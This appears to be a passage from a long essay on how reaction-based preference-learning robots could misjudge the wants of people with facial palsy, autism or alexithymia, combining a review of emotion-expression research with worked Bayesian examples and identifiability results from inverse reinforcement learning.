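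Across several methods, observers had more difficulty recognizing happiness in autistic people than in non-autistic people. This was true of the relived clips and the stories, and apparently of Brewer and colleagues' photographs too. Observers generally recognized autistic people's anger as well or better. Faso and colleagues also found that observers recognized autistic anger more accurately, in both posed and evoked expressions. Lampi's results are important evidence against the claim that autistic faces are hard to read in general, but they come from posed expressions.

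A preference-learning robot with the same difficulty would be fairly good at detecting when an autistic woman dislikes something, but would often miss when she likes it. It might learn to stop running a noisy motor but never learn that she enjoys the daylight. That would be better than reading her pleasure as anger, but the robot would do very little for her.

Hearing an autistic person's voice may not help when their face is hard to read. *How neurotypical listeners recognize emotions expressed through vocal cues* (2023) notes that autistic speakers often use pitch, loudness and speed differently from non-autistic speakers. But Cheang and colleagues cite a study by Grossman and colleagues in which autistic young people's expressions and voices seemed more awkward but were just as recognizable. How odd someone sounds to an observer is therefore a poor guide to whether the observer has understood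 them.

### The double empathy problem

Most early research attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed instead that the difficulty is mutual, because people with very different experiences of the world struggle to understand each other. He called this the double empathy problem. According to Cheang and colleagues, he based the idea on his own experience, anecdotes and limited interview-style evidence.

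Rutgers' *Getting Autism Right* describes interviews in which autistic participants said they found it particularly hard to connect with non-autistic people who misinterpreted their expressions. One recalled being told how happy they looked. Participants also felt that words such as "happy" and "sad" didn't adequately describe their emotions, and they often described physical sensations, especially in the stomach. A system that sorts emotions into categories such as happiness and sadness might therefore describe their feelings poorly even if it read their expressions well.

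Autistic and non-autistic people may misread each other because people seem to judge others' movements partly by comparison with their own. Keating and colleagues describe an experiment by Edey and colleagues in which people who normally walked fast saw other people's fast movements as less angry than slow walkers did. If people judge faces the same way, a non-autistic person who lowers her eyebrows when angry may not recognize anger in someone who shows it mainly with her mouth, and vice versa.

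Keating and colleagues found some support for this in non-autistic participants. Those whose spoken expressions were more consistent from one attempt to the next were better at recognizing other people's emotions, and consistency accounted for about 42% of the variation in their scores. In the autistic group, none of the measurements of expression predicted recognition, but people with higher IQs did better. The researchers suggest that autistic people may rely more on learned rules, such as "a downturned mouth means sadness", than on comparison with their own faces.

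The studies of observers only partly support Milton's idea. Sheppard and colleagues' viewers had trouble working out what autistic people were reacting to, and Cheang and colleagues' viewers followed the autistic narrators slightly less well. Lampi found the opposite for posed faces, and Foster and colleagues found both patterns. None of these studies tested whether autistic observers would do better.

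Brewer and colleagues tested whether autistic viewers read autistic faces especially well and found no such advantage. In a study by Edey and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic people made animations of triangles coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising each other. Non-autistic viewers understood the animations better when a non-autistic person had made them, but autistic viewers understood both kinds equally well. This fits the part of Milton's theory about non-autistic people misunderstanding autistic people, but it doesn't show that autistic people understand each other especially well.

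Keating and colleagues suggest that autistic and non-autistic faces may be "speaking a different language". The comparison is useful up to a point, but autistic people may not share one language of expression. The autistic participants' expressions differed more from one another than the non-autistic participants' did, and Brewer and colleagues also concluded that autistic expressions vary from person to person. Keating and Cook (2020), in *Facial Expression Production and Recognition in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, extend the point to movement in general, warning that two autistic people may understand each other's movements no better than an autistic and a non-autistic person do.

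Brewer and colleagues also tested how well a few participants recognized expressions in photographs of themselves and of others. The autistic people correctly identified 63% of their own expressions and 50% of other autistic people's. The non-autistic people correctly identified 81% of their own and 56% of other people's, although the difference within this small group was not quite significant. So people in general, not just autistic people, may have somewhat personal expressions.

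Cheang and colleagues tested this less directly by comparing viewers with more autistic traits to those with fewer. Those with more traits were no better at following the autistic narrators. However, even this group scored below the average for diagnosed autistic people on the trait questionnaire, and the researchers did not ask any of the viewers whether they had a diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence of how well autistic people would have done.

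The double empathy problem also concerns much more than faces. Two autistic people might get on well because they share interests, dislike small talk or expect less eye contact, even if neither can read the other's smile. In a study by Sasson and colleagues, non-autistic people formed worse first impressions of autistic people from videos, but not from transcripts of their speech. This suggests that how they spoke put viewers off. As with facial palsy, correcting a bad first impression may not correct a misread emotion.

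When videos are labeled to train software, the person in the video is probably a more reliable source than other labelers, autistic or not, provided that she can report what she felt. Non-autistic labelers may misinterpret autistic faces. Brewer and colleagues' results give no reason to expect autistic labelers to read a stranger's face better, although Milton's idea might suggest that they would. Autistic labelers' experience could still be valuable, especially for understanding the situation a person is in.

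Many autistic people camouflage, which includes deliberately displaying the expressions that others expect. Cheang and colleagues describe being misread as one reason for camouflaging, and cite research linking it to burnout. Camouflaging could make a robot overestimate how much someone likes something, the opposite of the error a still face can cause. If a woman has learned to smile whenever somebody does something for her, a robot may record that she likes everything it does, including running the noisy motor. She may also be very good at posing expressions in a laboratory, which could help explain Lampi's results, though this is speculation. It isn't known whether people keep camouflaging when they are alone with a machine. If they don't, a system trained on how they behave in company would misread them at home.

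### Who is missing from the studies

The autistic participants in these studies represent only some autistic people. Keating and colleagues' group had an average IQ of about 113, above the population average of 100, and an average age of about 30. Cheang and colleagues describe all their narrators as white, highly educated and financially secure, and nobody in their study had an intellectual disability. Only three of the 15 autistic people in Brewer and colleagues' photographs were women.

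Cheang and colleagues report that in Faso and colleagues' study, autistic women's expressions were less intense and harder to identify than autistic men's, but looked more natural. A learner trained mainly on autistic men might therefore be calibrated for stronger reactions than many autistic women give.

The tasks exclude many people. Participants had to understand instructions such as "imagine that you are angry", make the same face 16 times, tell a story from their own life, or rate their feelings on a scale. Someone who speaks very little or has a severe intellectual disability might be unable to do most of this. Keating and colleagues consulted autistic people about their procedure and made several changes, such as shorter blocks to reduce fatigue and an option to sit down. These changes made it easier to take part, but participants still had to follow spoken instructions.

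The expressions of autistic people with an intellectual disability may well differ from those in the published studies. Cheang and colleagues cite research by Capps and colleagues (1993), who found that autistic children with an intellectual disability were less expressive than those without one. Trevisan's meta-analysis also found that intellectual functioning affected the size of the differences between autistic and non-autistic people's expressions. An estimate based on adults with above-average IQs could therefore understate how often observers miss pleasure in autistic people with an intellectual disability.

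Laboratory experiments also leave out many of the things autistic people care about most. Trevisan told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that researchers face a trade-off between controlling the experiment and observing realistic social behavior. His colleague Elina Birmingham was investigating whether autistic people are more expressive when they talk about a special interest or a favorite toy. If they are, a robot might easily notice that someone loves trains but miss her everyday preferences, such as having the curtains open.

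To study people who speak little, researchers would need a different way to establish what those people feel. The speakers studied by Foster and colleagues had reported being happy, so the researchers could show that observers misjudged their happiness. When a person can't report her feelings, researchers often ask a parent or carer, who may know her signals very well but still has to interpret them. If the carer's judgement and the software's output differ on whether she enjoyed the daylight, researchers can't tell from the video alone which is right.

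## Alexithymia: when feelings are hard to show and hard to report

People with alexithymia have trouble putting their feelings into words, even if they speak fluently about other things. They may also show less on their faces, so software that learns from people's reactions may misread them, and they may be unable to correct it. How much harm this does depends partly on whether people who can't name their feelings still know what they want.

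### The Toronto Alexithymia Scale

Researchers usually measure alexithymia with a questionnaire, the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale. As Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia explain in *Investigating alexithymia in autism* (2019), people rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for a total between 20 and 100. A score of 61 or more counts as high alexithymia. Someone who chose the middle answer every time would score 60, so people can reach the cut-off without giving extreme answers.

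Some of the statements concern difficulty identifying feelings, such as being confused about which emotion one has. Others concern difficulty describing feelings, such as struggling to find words for them. The rest concern externally oriented thinking, a habit of attending to outside events instead of one's inner life, though some researchers doubt that this part of the scale is reliable. The original description of alexithymia, from the 1970s, also included a limited imagination, which the scale doesn't measure.

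Asking people to rate their own trouble reporting feelings can be unreliable, because they may not know they have it. A man who has never been able to tell anxiety from hunger may assume that everyone finds this hard and rate himself as average.

An interview can check a person's questionnaire score. In *Alexithymia and the Reduced Ability to Represent the Value*, Starita and di Pellegrino (2018) selected people with very low or high scores on an alexithymia questionnaire and then interviewed them. The interview contradicted the questionnaire for eight people, compared with 41 who went on to complete the study. Because everyone with a middling score had already been left out, the two methods would probably disagree more often in an ordinary group.

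To assess alexithymia in children, researchers can ask their parents. One questionnaire for parents asks whether the child has trouble finding words for feelings, and whether the child says "I don't know" when asked why they are upset. But parents can only go by what a child says and does, and a quiet child may understand her own feelings well. Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham's *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder* (2016) describes an earlier study in which both parents and children filled out questionnaires. Both sets of scores showed more alexithymia among autistic children, but the parents' scores were unrelated to the children's.

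Researchers can also use tasks that don't mention feelings. In *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder*, Shah, Catmur and Bird (2016) asked 40 adults to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse, and compared the counts with readings from a finger sensor. People with higher alexithymia scores counted less accurately (a correlation of -0.58). The questionnaire therefore seems to measure more than people's opinions of themselves, although sensing one's heart is not the same as understanding one's feelings.

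### How common it is

Kinnaird and colleagues combined 15 studies that had given the Toronto scale to autistic and non-autistic people. Nine of them reported how many people reached the cut-off. On average, 49.93% of autistic participants did, with a range of 33% to 63% between studies, compared with 4.89% of non-autistic participants. A later meta-analysis, *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, drew on 18 studies and gave a lower estimate for autistic people. In it, 204 of 497 autistic people (41.0%) scored 61 or more, compared with 25 of 508 non-autistic people (4.9%).

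Autistic adults at specialist clinics have higher rates of alexithymia, from 55.7% to 66.2% according to *Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users*. Perhaps people whose feelings confuse them are more likely to need a clinic. A more recent review, *Alexithymia in neurodevelopmental populations*, gives 33–63% for autistic people, the same range that Kinnaird and colleagues found.

The comparison groups probably exaggerate the difference. Estimates for the general population are usually 10–12%, about twice the rate in these groups. Researchers often exclude people with psychiatric conditions, who are more likely to have alexithymia, from comparison groups. If the true rate among non-autistic people is about 10%, high alexithymia is roughly four times as common in autistic people, rather than eight. Depression and anxiety could also inflate the difference, since both are common in autistic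 people and closely related to alexithymia. Only one of the 15 studies in Kinnaird and colleagues' review adjusted for them, and in that study the difference shrank but didn't disappear.

A person who scores 60 is hardly different from one who scores 61, so these percentages don't divide autistic people into two kinds. Kinnaird and colleagues point out that researchers have validated the scale only for autistic people without an intellectual disability, so nobody knows how common alexithymia is among people who can't complete a written questionnaire about their feelings.

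### Bird and Cook's hypothesis

In 2013, the psychologists Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook proposed that the emotional difficulties researchers had attributed to autism come from alexithymia instead. On this view, an autistic person without alexithymia should recognize and respond to emotions about as well as anyone else. Studies would still find differences between autistic and non-autistic groups, because the autistic group would contain many more people with alexithymia.

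If the hypothesis is right, the difference should disappear when researchers match the two groups for alexithymia. When they measure both alexithymia and autistic traits in everyone, only alexithymia should predict the difficulty.

Much of the early support came from studies of how people recognize other people's emotions. Cook and colleagues found that autistic and non-autistic adults with similar alexithymia scores were equally good at recognizing emotions in photographs of faces. In *Differences Between Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults in the Recognition of Anger*, Keating, Fraser and colleagues (2021) matched 31 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults for alexithymia and showed them moving dots that traced actors' faces. The groups still differed in recognizing anger. Alexithymia may therefore explain how people read emotions in photographs without fully explaining how they read them in moving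 faces.

A preference learner reads the person's face, so the robot can learn from the woman's expressions only if they show what she feels. Her own ability to read faces doesn't affect this.

### Testing it on children's expressions

Trevisan and colleagues were testing this hypothesis when they linked children's expressiveness to alexithymia and not to autistic traits. The 34 children, half of them autistic, were aged 7 to 13 and attended one-day summer camps at a university. Each child watched about 12 minutes of video clips on a laptop, including one of the cartoon ogre Shrek brushing his teeth with worm guts. The webcam secretly filmed the child's face, and software estimated 30 times a second whether it showed joy, a negative emotion (a category that included surprise) or no emotion. Parents filled in questionnaires about their child's alexithymia and autistic traits.

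The table shows how each trait correlated with the amount of time that the software detected each kind of expression.

| Expression | Alexithymia | Autistic traits |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | -0.37 | 0.01 |
| Positive | -0.13 | -0.03 |
| Neutral | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Children with more alexithymia showed fewer negative expressions and looked neutral more often. Children with more autistic traits also looked neutral more often, but this correlation fell to 0.04 once the researchers accounted for alexithymia.

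The researchers then combined the three measures into a single score for expressiveness. Age, sex and IQ together explained 7.8% of the variation in this score, autistic traits explained another 0.7%, and alexithymia another 34.6%. Since the two traits overlap, the result could have depended on which one the researchers entered first. When they entered alexithymia first, it still explained 31.6%, and autistic traits added 3.7%.

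This looks like strong support for Bird and Cook, but there are several reasons for caution. One is that parents judge a child's alexithymia partly by how much emotion the child shows. If a girl rarely frowns or complains, her parents may conclude that she has trouble recognizing her feelings, and the software will also score her as inexpressive. Some of the 34.6% may therefore arise because both measures partly capture how expressive a child is.

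The software's output is also odd. The software detected negative emotion during 48% of the video for the non-autistic children and 60% for the autistic children, but the clips came from children's films, documentaries and home videos, so the children are very unlikely to have been unhappy for that long. The software may have counted looks of concentration as negative emotion, in which case the children with more alexithymia may only have differed in how they concentrated.

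The comparison between the groups fits the hypothesis less well. The autistic children had much higher alexithymia scores (17.3 on average against 8.4, on a scale from 0 to 42), so they should have shown fewer negative expressions than the other children. If anything they showed more, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The only group result that fitted the prediction was that the autistic children had neutral expressions more often. Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge that the group results are less clear than the correlations.

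Alexithymia had no significant link with positive expressions, which is the result most relevant to robots. Trevisan and colleagues suggest that people with alexithymia may suppress signs of anger or sadness to avoid distress and conflict, which would give them no reason to hide joy. If so, a robot would notice when such a person enjoyed something but miss when she disliked it. With autistic people the opposite error seems most likely, because observers tend to miss their happiness. A robot might make both errors with an autistic woman who has alexithymia.

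However, the study is too small to establish that positive and negative expressions differ in this way. With 34 children, a measured correlation of -0.13 is compatible with a true value from about -0.45 to 0.22, a range that includes the correlation for negative expressions. Studies of adults also have conflicting results. In one described by Trevisan and colleagues, therapy patients with more alexithymia expressed less negative emotion but just as much positive emotion. In another, people with more alexithymia showed less of both as they talked about their past.

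Evidence from adults also suggests that alexithymia doesn't explain everything. In the motion recordings by Keating and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic people still posed emotions differently after the researchers accounted for alexithymia. Trevisan studied spontaneous expressions rather than posed ones, so both results could be correct. Alexithymia probably explains some of what people have called autistic expression, and a designer who knows only that a user is autistic has little idea which difficulty to expect.

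### When the person's own report is uncertain

If a robot's software classifies a woman with facial palsy as indifferent to daylight, she can say that she loves it. Her face is a poor guide to her feelings, but her reports of them are as reliable as anyone's, so researchers can check the software against what she says. If the software classifies a woman with alexithymia as indifferent and she says "I don't know" or "fine, I suppose", her answer doesn't confirm that the software was right. She may be indifferent, or she may have a strong feeling that she can't identify.

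Some simple mathematics shows how this affects an attempt to test the software. Let *f* be what a person feels, *r* the software's reading and *s* the person's own report. If the software's errors have nothing to do with the person's errors, and both measures rise and fall roughly in proportion to the feeling, then:

correlation(r, s) = correlation(r, f) × correlation(s, f)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the software's readings correlate at 0.6 with the true feelings of each of two women. One woman's reports correlate at 0.95 with her feelings. The other has alexithymia, and her reports correlate at only 0.4 with hers. If the software is tested against these reports, it will appear to correlate at 0.57 with the first woman's feelings and only 0.24 with the second's, although it reads both equally well. An engineer who saw only the 0.24 couldn't tell whether the software or the report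 was inaccurate.

The errors might also be related. Trevisan and colleagues raise the possibility that people learn what they feel partly from their own expressions. If so, a face that barely moves could lead both the software and the woman to underestimate her feelings, and their estimates would match even though both were wrong.

*Improving the measurement of alexithymia in autistic adults* lists trouble distinguishing between emotions of the same valence among the typical difficulties. Still, Trevisan and colleagues note that someone may know she is upset without knowing which emotion it is. Such a person can't say whether the noisy motor makes her angry or anxious, but she can say that it bothers her. Her answer would be enough for the robot to decide whether to stop the motor.

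### Feeling, naming and wanting

Someone who can't name a feeling may still have it, so some researchers divide alexithymia into two types. According to *The Impact of a Novel Mimicry Task for Increasing Emotion Recognition*, people with type 1 react less strongly and have trouble interpreting their emotions, while people with type 2 react normally but can't interpret or describe the reaction. A still face might therefore be a fairly accurate sign of what someone with type 1 feels, but it could mislead observers about someone with type 2.

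The Toronto scale can't reliably tell these types apart. It mostly asks about identifying and describing feelings, and Kinnaird and colleagues note that critics have faulted it for not measuring how readily a person becomes emotional. Two people could both score 70 even if one has intense feelings and the other has hardly any. Starita and di Pellegrino nonetheless assume that the people they selected with the scale had type 2.

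Knowing what you want is different from knowing what you feel. A woman may be certain that she wants the curtains open but have no idea whether daylight makes her cheerful, calm or just less sleepy. But if people work out what they want by noticing how things make them feel, trouble identifying feelings could also leave her unsure whether she wants the curtains open. Experiments in which people with alexithymia made choices provide some evidence on this.

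### Does the wording change the choice?

A change of wording might easily sway someone with unclear preferences. Shah and colleagues measured this with a gambling task. In a typical trial, a participant received £50 and could either keep £20 for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of keeping all £50 and a 60% chance of keeping nothing. On other trials, the researchers described the certain option as losing £30. The two descriptions mean the same thing, and the gamble is also worth £20 on average. But people tend to gamble more when the certain option sounds like a loss. The size of this increase is called the framing effect.

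Among the 20 non-autistic participants, the framing effect was smaller in those with more alexithymia (a correlation of -0.49) and larger in those who counted their heartbeats more accurately (0.55). Alexithymia seems to have made participants' choices more consistent, probably because the word "lose" produces an unpleasant feeling, which affects people less if they perceive it less clearly.

The 20 autistic participants had similar alexithymia scores to the non-autistic participants but a smaller framing effect, so alexithymia can't explain the difference between the groups. Within the autistic group, alexithymia had no relationship with the framing effect (0.03). Shah and colleagues suggest that autistic people rely more on rules than on feelings in such choices, so how well they perceive their feelings matters less. They describe a similar pattern in moral judgments, which alexithymia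 affected only in people who weren't autistic.

Other studies also find that autistic people choose consistently. Molins, Ben-Hassen Jemni and colleagues (2024), in *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts*, found in a similar task that the loss wording increased gambling by 25 percentage points in 25 non-autistic adults but by five points in 27 autistic adults. Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017), in *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, asked people to choose between two products while a third, less attractive product was also available. Changing the third product often changed which of the other two people preferred, but less often if they were autistic. A robot may therefore learn more about what an autistic woman wants from her choices than from her face.

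The link between alexithymia and consistent choices is much less certain. The evidence comes from 20 non-autistic people, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from -0.77 to -0.06. *COVID-19 stressor reduces risk taking* also used a framing task. Among participants who hadn't been through the study's stressful procedure, neither alexithymia nor the ability to sense their own bodies predicted how often they gambled under either wording. This doesn't support Shah and colleagues' result, though it isn't quite the same test, because the analysis looked at each wording separately and not at the difference between them.

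People can also choose consistently without knowing what they want. A participant who always took the certain option, just to get the experiment over with, would show no framing effect. The certain option and the gamble were worth the same on average, so the task can't show whether anyone chose the one that suited them better.

### Learning what is good

People with high alexithymia have had more difficulty in experiments where some options are better than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of decision making under ambiguity in alexithymia*, compared 42 medical university students with high alexithymia scores and 44 with low scores. In one task, the students drew 100 cards from four decks. Two decks paid well at first but lost money in the long run, and the other two paid less but came out ahead. Nobody told the students which were which. The students with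 high alexithymia chose more often from the bad decks, and the gap was clearest in the last 20 draws, by which time the others had mostly learned to avoid those decks.

In the other task, the students bet on dice and could see the odds, and the two groups did about equally well. So the students with alexithymia could pursue what they wanted when they knew which option would get it, but they had more trouble working this out from a mixture of wins and losses. *Interoception and psychopathology* describes a theory that would explain this, in which people remember how the consequences of a choice felt in the body and use the memory to value the options next time. Someone who doesn't perceive these feelings clearly would have less information to use. In the framing task, ignoring such feelings may be an advantage, because they come from the wording and give no information about the money.

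Starita and di Pellegrino found a milder difficulty. Their participants saw pairs of unfamiliar symbols and learned by trial and error which one was more likely to earn a thumbs-up. In the easiest pair, one symbol earned it 80% of the time and the other 20%; in the hardest, one earned it 60% of the time and the other 40%. People with high alexithymia learned as accurately as people with low alexithymia and needed about as much practice. But they took about 0.15 seconds longer over the hardest pair than the easiest, while the low scorers did not slow significantly. Later, the high scorers were also slower to avoid the worse of two bad symbols.

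These results suggest that a person with alexithymia may have quite clear preferences about familiar things but take longer to form them about new ones. If so, a robot should not give too much weight to the first few times she accepts or refuses something it has never done before. After a year of having the curtains open in the morning, her choice about them would deserve about as much trust as anyone else's.

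That is a fairly large extrapolation, though. Zhang's and Starita's participants were students without serious depression, chosen for their extreme scores. The researchers also decided which outcomes were good by attaching money or a thumbs-up to them. A woman with alexithymia has no such signal when deciding whether she prefers to wake in daylight or in the dark, so she may have to rely on the feelings she finds hard to identify. Farmer and colleagues used consumer products, which are closer to everyday preferences, but their results concern autism, not alexithymia. Researchers could test whether alexithymia makes everyday preferences less clear by offering people with high and low scores the same ordinary choices on several days and checking whether the high scorers change their minds more often.

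## What a reaction-based learner would conclude about these people

Nobody seems to have recorded a deployed robot making the errors described here. They are the errors an invented reaction model would make about people whose reactions differ from it in the ways that the studies of facial palsy, autism and alexithymia suggest. The size of any real error would depend on the software and the person.

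Suppose the robot's software classifies each reaction as positive, neutral or negative, and its designers assume the following chances.

| What the person wants | Positive reading | Neutral reading | Negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the option | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Is indifferent | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Dislikes the option | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The robot first treats liking, indifference and dislike as equally probable, then updates with Bayes' rule after each reading. The 0.60 is probably too high, since the textbook expression appears in only about a fifth of emotional episodes.

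### Pleasure that looks like indifference

The woman with the curtains likes daylight, but her face moves little. Over 20 mornings the software records 3 positive, 15 neutral and 2 negative readings. To compare indifference with liking, the robot divides the probability of these readings under one by their probability under the other:

(0.15 / 0.60)³ × (0.70 / 0.30)¹⁵ × (0.15 / 0.10)² ≈ 11,600

The three positive readings favor liking by 64 to 1, but the 15 neutral ones favor indifference by about 330,000 to 1. The robot ends up over 99.9% sure she doesn't care. Another 20 mornings with the same mix of readings would square the odds, to about 135 million to 1.

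Now suppose the robot had a reaction model fitted to her.

| What she wants | Positive reading | Neutral reading | Negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the option | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Is indifferent | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Dislikes the option | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The same 20 readings now give about a 55% chance that she likes the daylight, 37% that she dislikes it and 8% that she is indifferent. The robot's estimate reflects its uncertainty about what she wants, which is a good reason to ask her. If it learned from her face alone, it would need about 145 mornings, on average, before the odds that she likes the daylight rather than dislikes it reached 19 to 1.

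In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who choose irrationally and found that misspecified models had a similar effect. Wrong assumptions about the person distorted the inferred rewards far more than the irrationality itself did. Irrationality sometimes even improved the inference when the learner knew about it.

### Pleasure that looks like dislike

A woman with one-sided palsy also likes the daylight, but the software takes her lopsided smile for contempt. Over 20 mornings it records 3 positive, 5 neutral and 12 negative readings. (These are the proportions in the median score of 15/−60 before smile surgery, if one treats the score as a frequency. It came from posed smiles, so this is only a way of choosing plausible numbers.)

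Under the designers' model, neutral readings are equally likely whether she likes or dislikes the option, so they don't affect the odds. Each negative reading favors dislike by 6 to 1, and each positive one favors liking by the same amount. There are nine more negative readings than positive ones, so together the readings favor dislike by 6⁹ to 1, or about 10 million to one.

Her face probably produces negative readings both when she is pleased and when she is displeased. If so, even a learner with a perfect model of her face would learn little from it about whether she is pleased. If her displeasure reliably produced positive readings, a learner that knew this could swap the labels and, in principle, learn as much as it would from a typical face, but there is no reason to expect such a consistent reversal.

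### Confusing, late and exaggerated reactions

Some people's expressions of different feelings overlap, rather than being still or reversed. For example, people with more alexithymia posed anger and happiness less distinctly. Suppose the robot reads someone's reactions as positive, neutral or negative with probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 when she likes something, and 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35 when she dislikes it. Each negative reading beyond the number of positive ones should then favor dislike by only 1.4 to 1, but the robot still counts it as 6 to 1.

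If the robot took 20 readings, negative ones would outnumber positive ones a little under a quarter of the time, even though she likes the option. With two more negative readings than positive, the robot would favor dislike over liking by 36 to 1, when the right odds are about 2 to 1. Unlike the errors about the curtains, this one tends to go away with more data, but the robot may act on it before then.

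A reaction can also come at the wrong time. Cui and colleagues note that people react after a variable delay, and sometimes before an event they see coming. Suppose the robot opens the curtains and ten seconds later starts the vacuum cleaner, which the woman hates. Her facial expressions are typical, but they appear ten seconds late. Over 20 mornings, her pleasure at the daylight produces 12 positive, 6 neutral and 2 negative readings, all of which the robot attributes to the vacuum cleaner. It concludes that she likes vacuuming, at odds of 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) to one. It then counts her irritation at the noise against whatever happens next, perhaps breakfast.

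This error depends on a fixed routine. If the robot varied the order of events and the gaps between them, her late reactions would coincide with different events and mostly form no consistent pattern, which is less harmful than always attributing them to breakfast.

Even a robot that gets the direction of every preference right can misjudge its strength, as Foster and colleagues' observers may have done with autistic speakers' sadness and anger. Suppose an autistic woman's pleasure at the daylight is worth +2 to her and the noise of the curtain motor is worth −1. Opening the curtains is worth +1 overall, so the robot should do it. If the software triples her displeasure, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the robot keeps the curtains shut. (Tripling is an invented figure, and observers' ratings of silent clips don't tell us how much a robot would exaggerate.)

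When an action has both good and bad parts, as most do, a robot will be too cautious with someone whose displeasure looks stronger than it is. That person might reasonably find the robot patronizing.

### Adding up several people's reactions

A robot in a shared home has to weigh people's preferences against each other, and a simple way is to add up how pleased everyone seems. In the earlier formula for observers' errors, the multiplier *a* measures how closely a reading follows the person's feeling *f*. Suppose, leaving out the constant and the noise, that two people share a living room where the robot can play music.

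| Person | Feeling about the music (*f*) | Multiplier (*a*) | Reading (*a* × *f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive housemate | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Housemate with a still face | −3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Total | −2 | | +0.6 |

The robot plays the music because the person who mildly enjoys it reacts more visibly than the person who can hardly bear it. The robot is right about who likes the music and who dislikes it, so testing it on each person separately might not reveal the problem.

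Averaging the software's scores across people, as Cui and colleagues did with the robot arm, also gives more influence to people whose scores vary more. If members of a household disagreed, the reactions of the more expressive people would count for more.

Rescaling everyone's readings to the same range stops the most expressive person from dominating, but it assumes that everyone cares equally about everything, and it magnifies any camera error in the readings of the still face. It also doesn't settle whether adding up feelings is the right way to run a household. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

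### Removing an option removes the evidence

So far the robot has watched for 20 mornings before doing anything. A real one would probably act sooner. Suppose it stops opening the curtains once it is 95% sure that the woman dislikes having them opened. Under the designers' model, three negative readings in a row make it 98% sure.

Someone who likes daylight and has a typical face has a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.10³) of starting with three negative readings. For the woman whose smile looks like contempt, the chance is about 22% (0.60³). If that happens, she loses her daylight after three mornings.

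After that, the robot records no more of her reactions to the curtains being open. Even if surgery makes her smile symmetrical or the manufacturer improves the software, the robot won't detect its mistake, because it no longer opens the curtains. The muted woman could lose her daylight in the same way if the robot calculates that opening the curtains isn't worth the electricity.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train language models on people's judgments, describes a similar feedback loop. Developers estimate a reward from data and then optimize it, which changes the data the system will meet next. The review focuses mostly on rewards that are too high for some outputs, because optimizing them leads a language model to produce verbose or exaggerated text. People can see that text and complain about it, but when a robot underestimates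 how much someone likes an option, it stops offering the option, and the person sees no error to complain about.

The robot could retry discarded options now and then. This would help someone whose reactions it had misread three times by chance, but it wouldn't help the woman with the lopsided smile much, because when the robot opened the curtains and she smiled, it would record contempt again.

### Two women, one set of readings

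Letting the robot learn each person's reaction model from footage of that person may not solve this problem, because different combinations of a preference and the way a face shows it can produce the same footage.

Suppose one woman strongly likes daylight (*f* = 8) but has a nearly still face (*a* = 0.1). Another hardly cares about it (*f* = 1) but has an expressive face (*a* = 0.8). The average reading is 0.8 for both. If the noise is also the same, the robot can't tell them apart, however long it watches them react to the curtains. It can learn the product of *a* and *f*, but not either one separately. With coarser readings, the robot can also confuse strong liking with complete indifference. If an expressive person doesn't care about daylight, but her stray smiles and frowns give her the chances 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10, she will match the muted woman who strongly likes it.

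*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states the general point as a short theorem. If two possible worlds produce identical distributions of passively collected data but the right action differs between them, any procedure that uses only those data will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. The curtains example illustrates the proof. The robot sees the same things in both worlds, so it must open the curtains with the same probability *q* in each. If opening them is right in only one world, the robot succeeds with probability *q* there and at most 1 − *q* in the other, and these can't both be above one half.

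More footage doesn't change this result, but the theorem no longer applies if the person reliably states a preference, if someone intervenes to create a situation where the two worlds would differ, or if there is a good reason to rule out one of those worlds.

Even without such evidence, the robot can rank a woman's options correctly from her average readings if her *a* is positive and stays the same from one event to the next, because a small positive multiplier shrinks all the averages by the same proportion. She might smile faintly at the daylight and even more faintly at the radio. But the robot can't tell from the readings alone whether *a* is positive, because *a* × *f* equals (−*a*) × (−*f*). A woman who enjoys daylight and has a face that reads in reverse gives the same readings as a woman who hates it and has a typical face.

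*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes misspecification, where the learner's model of the person is wrong, from partial identifiability, where several sets of preferences fit the data even if the model is right. Designers who fix *a* at the typical value give the robot a misspecified model of anyone with an unusual face. Leaving *a* open avoids that mistake, but then the robot can't identify the preference.

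### What the theorems about actions prove

Most of the mathematics on this problem concerns actions rather than reactions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers the rewards someone is pursuing from their actions. This requires a model of how people's wants lead to actions, just as a reaction-based learner needs a model of how people's wants lead to expressions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume the learner already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They call the process that turns the person's rewards into behavior a "planner", and prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behavior.

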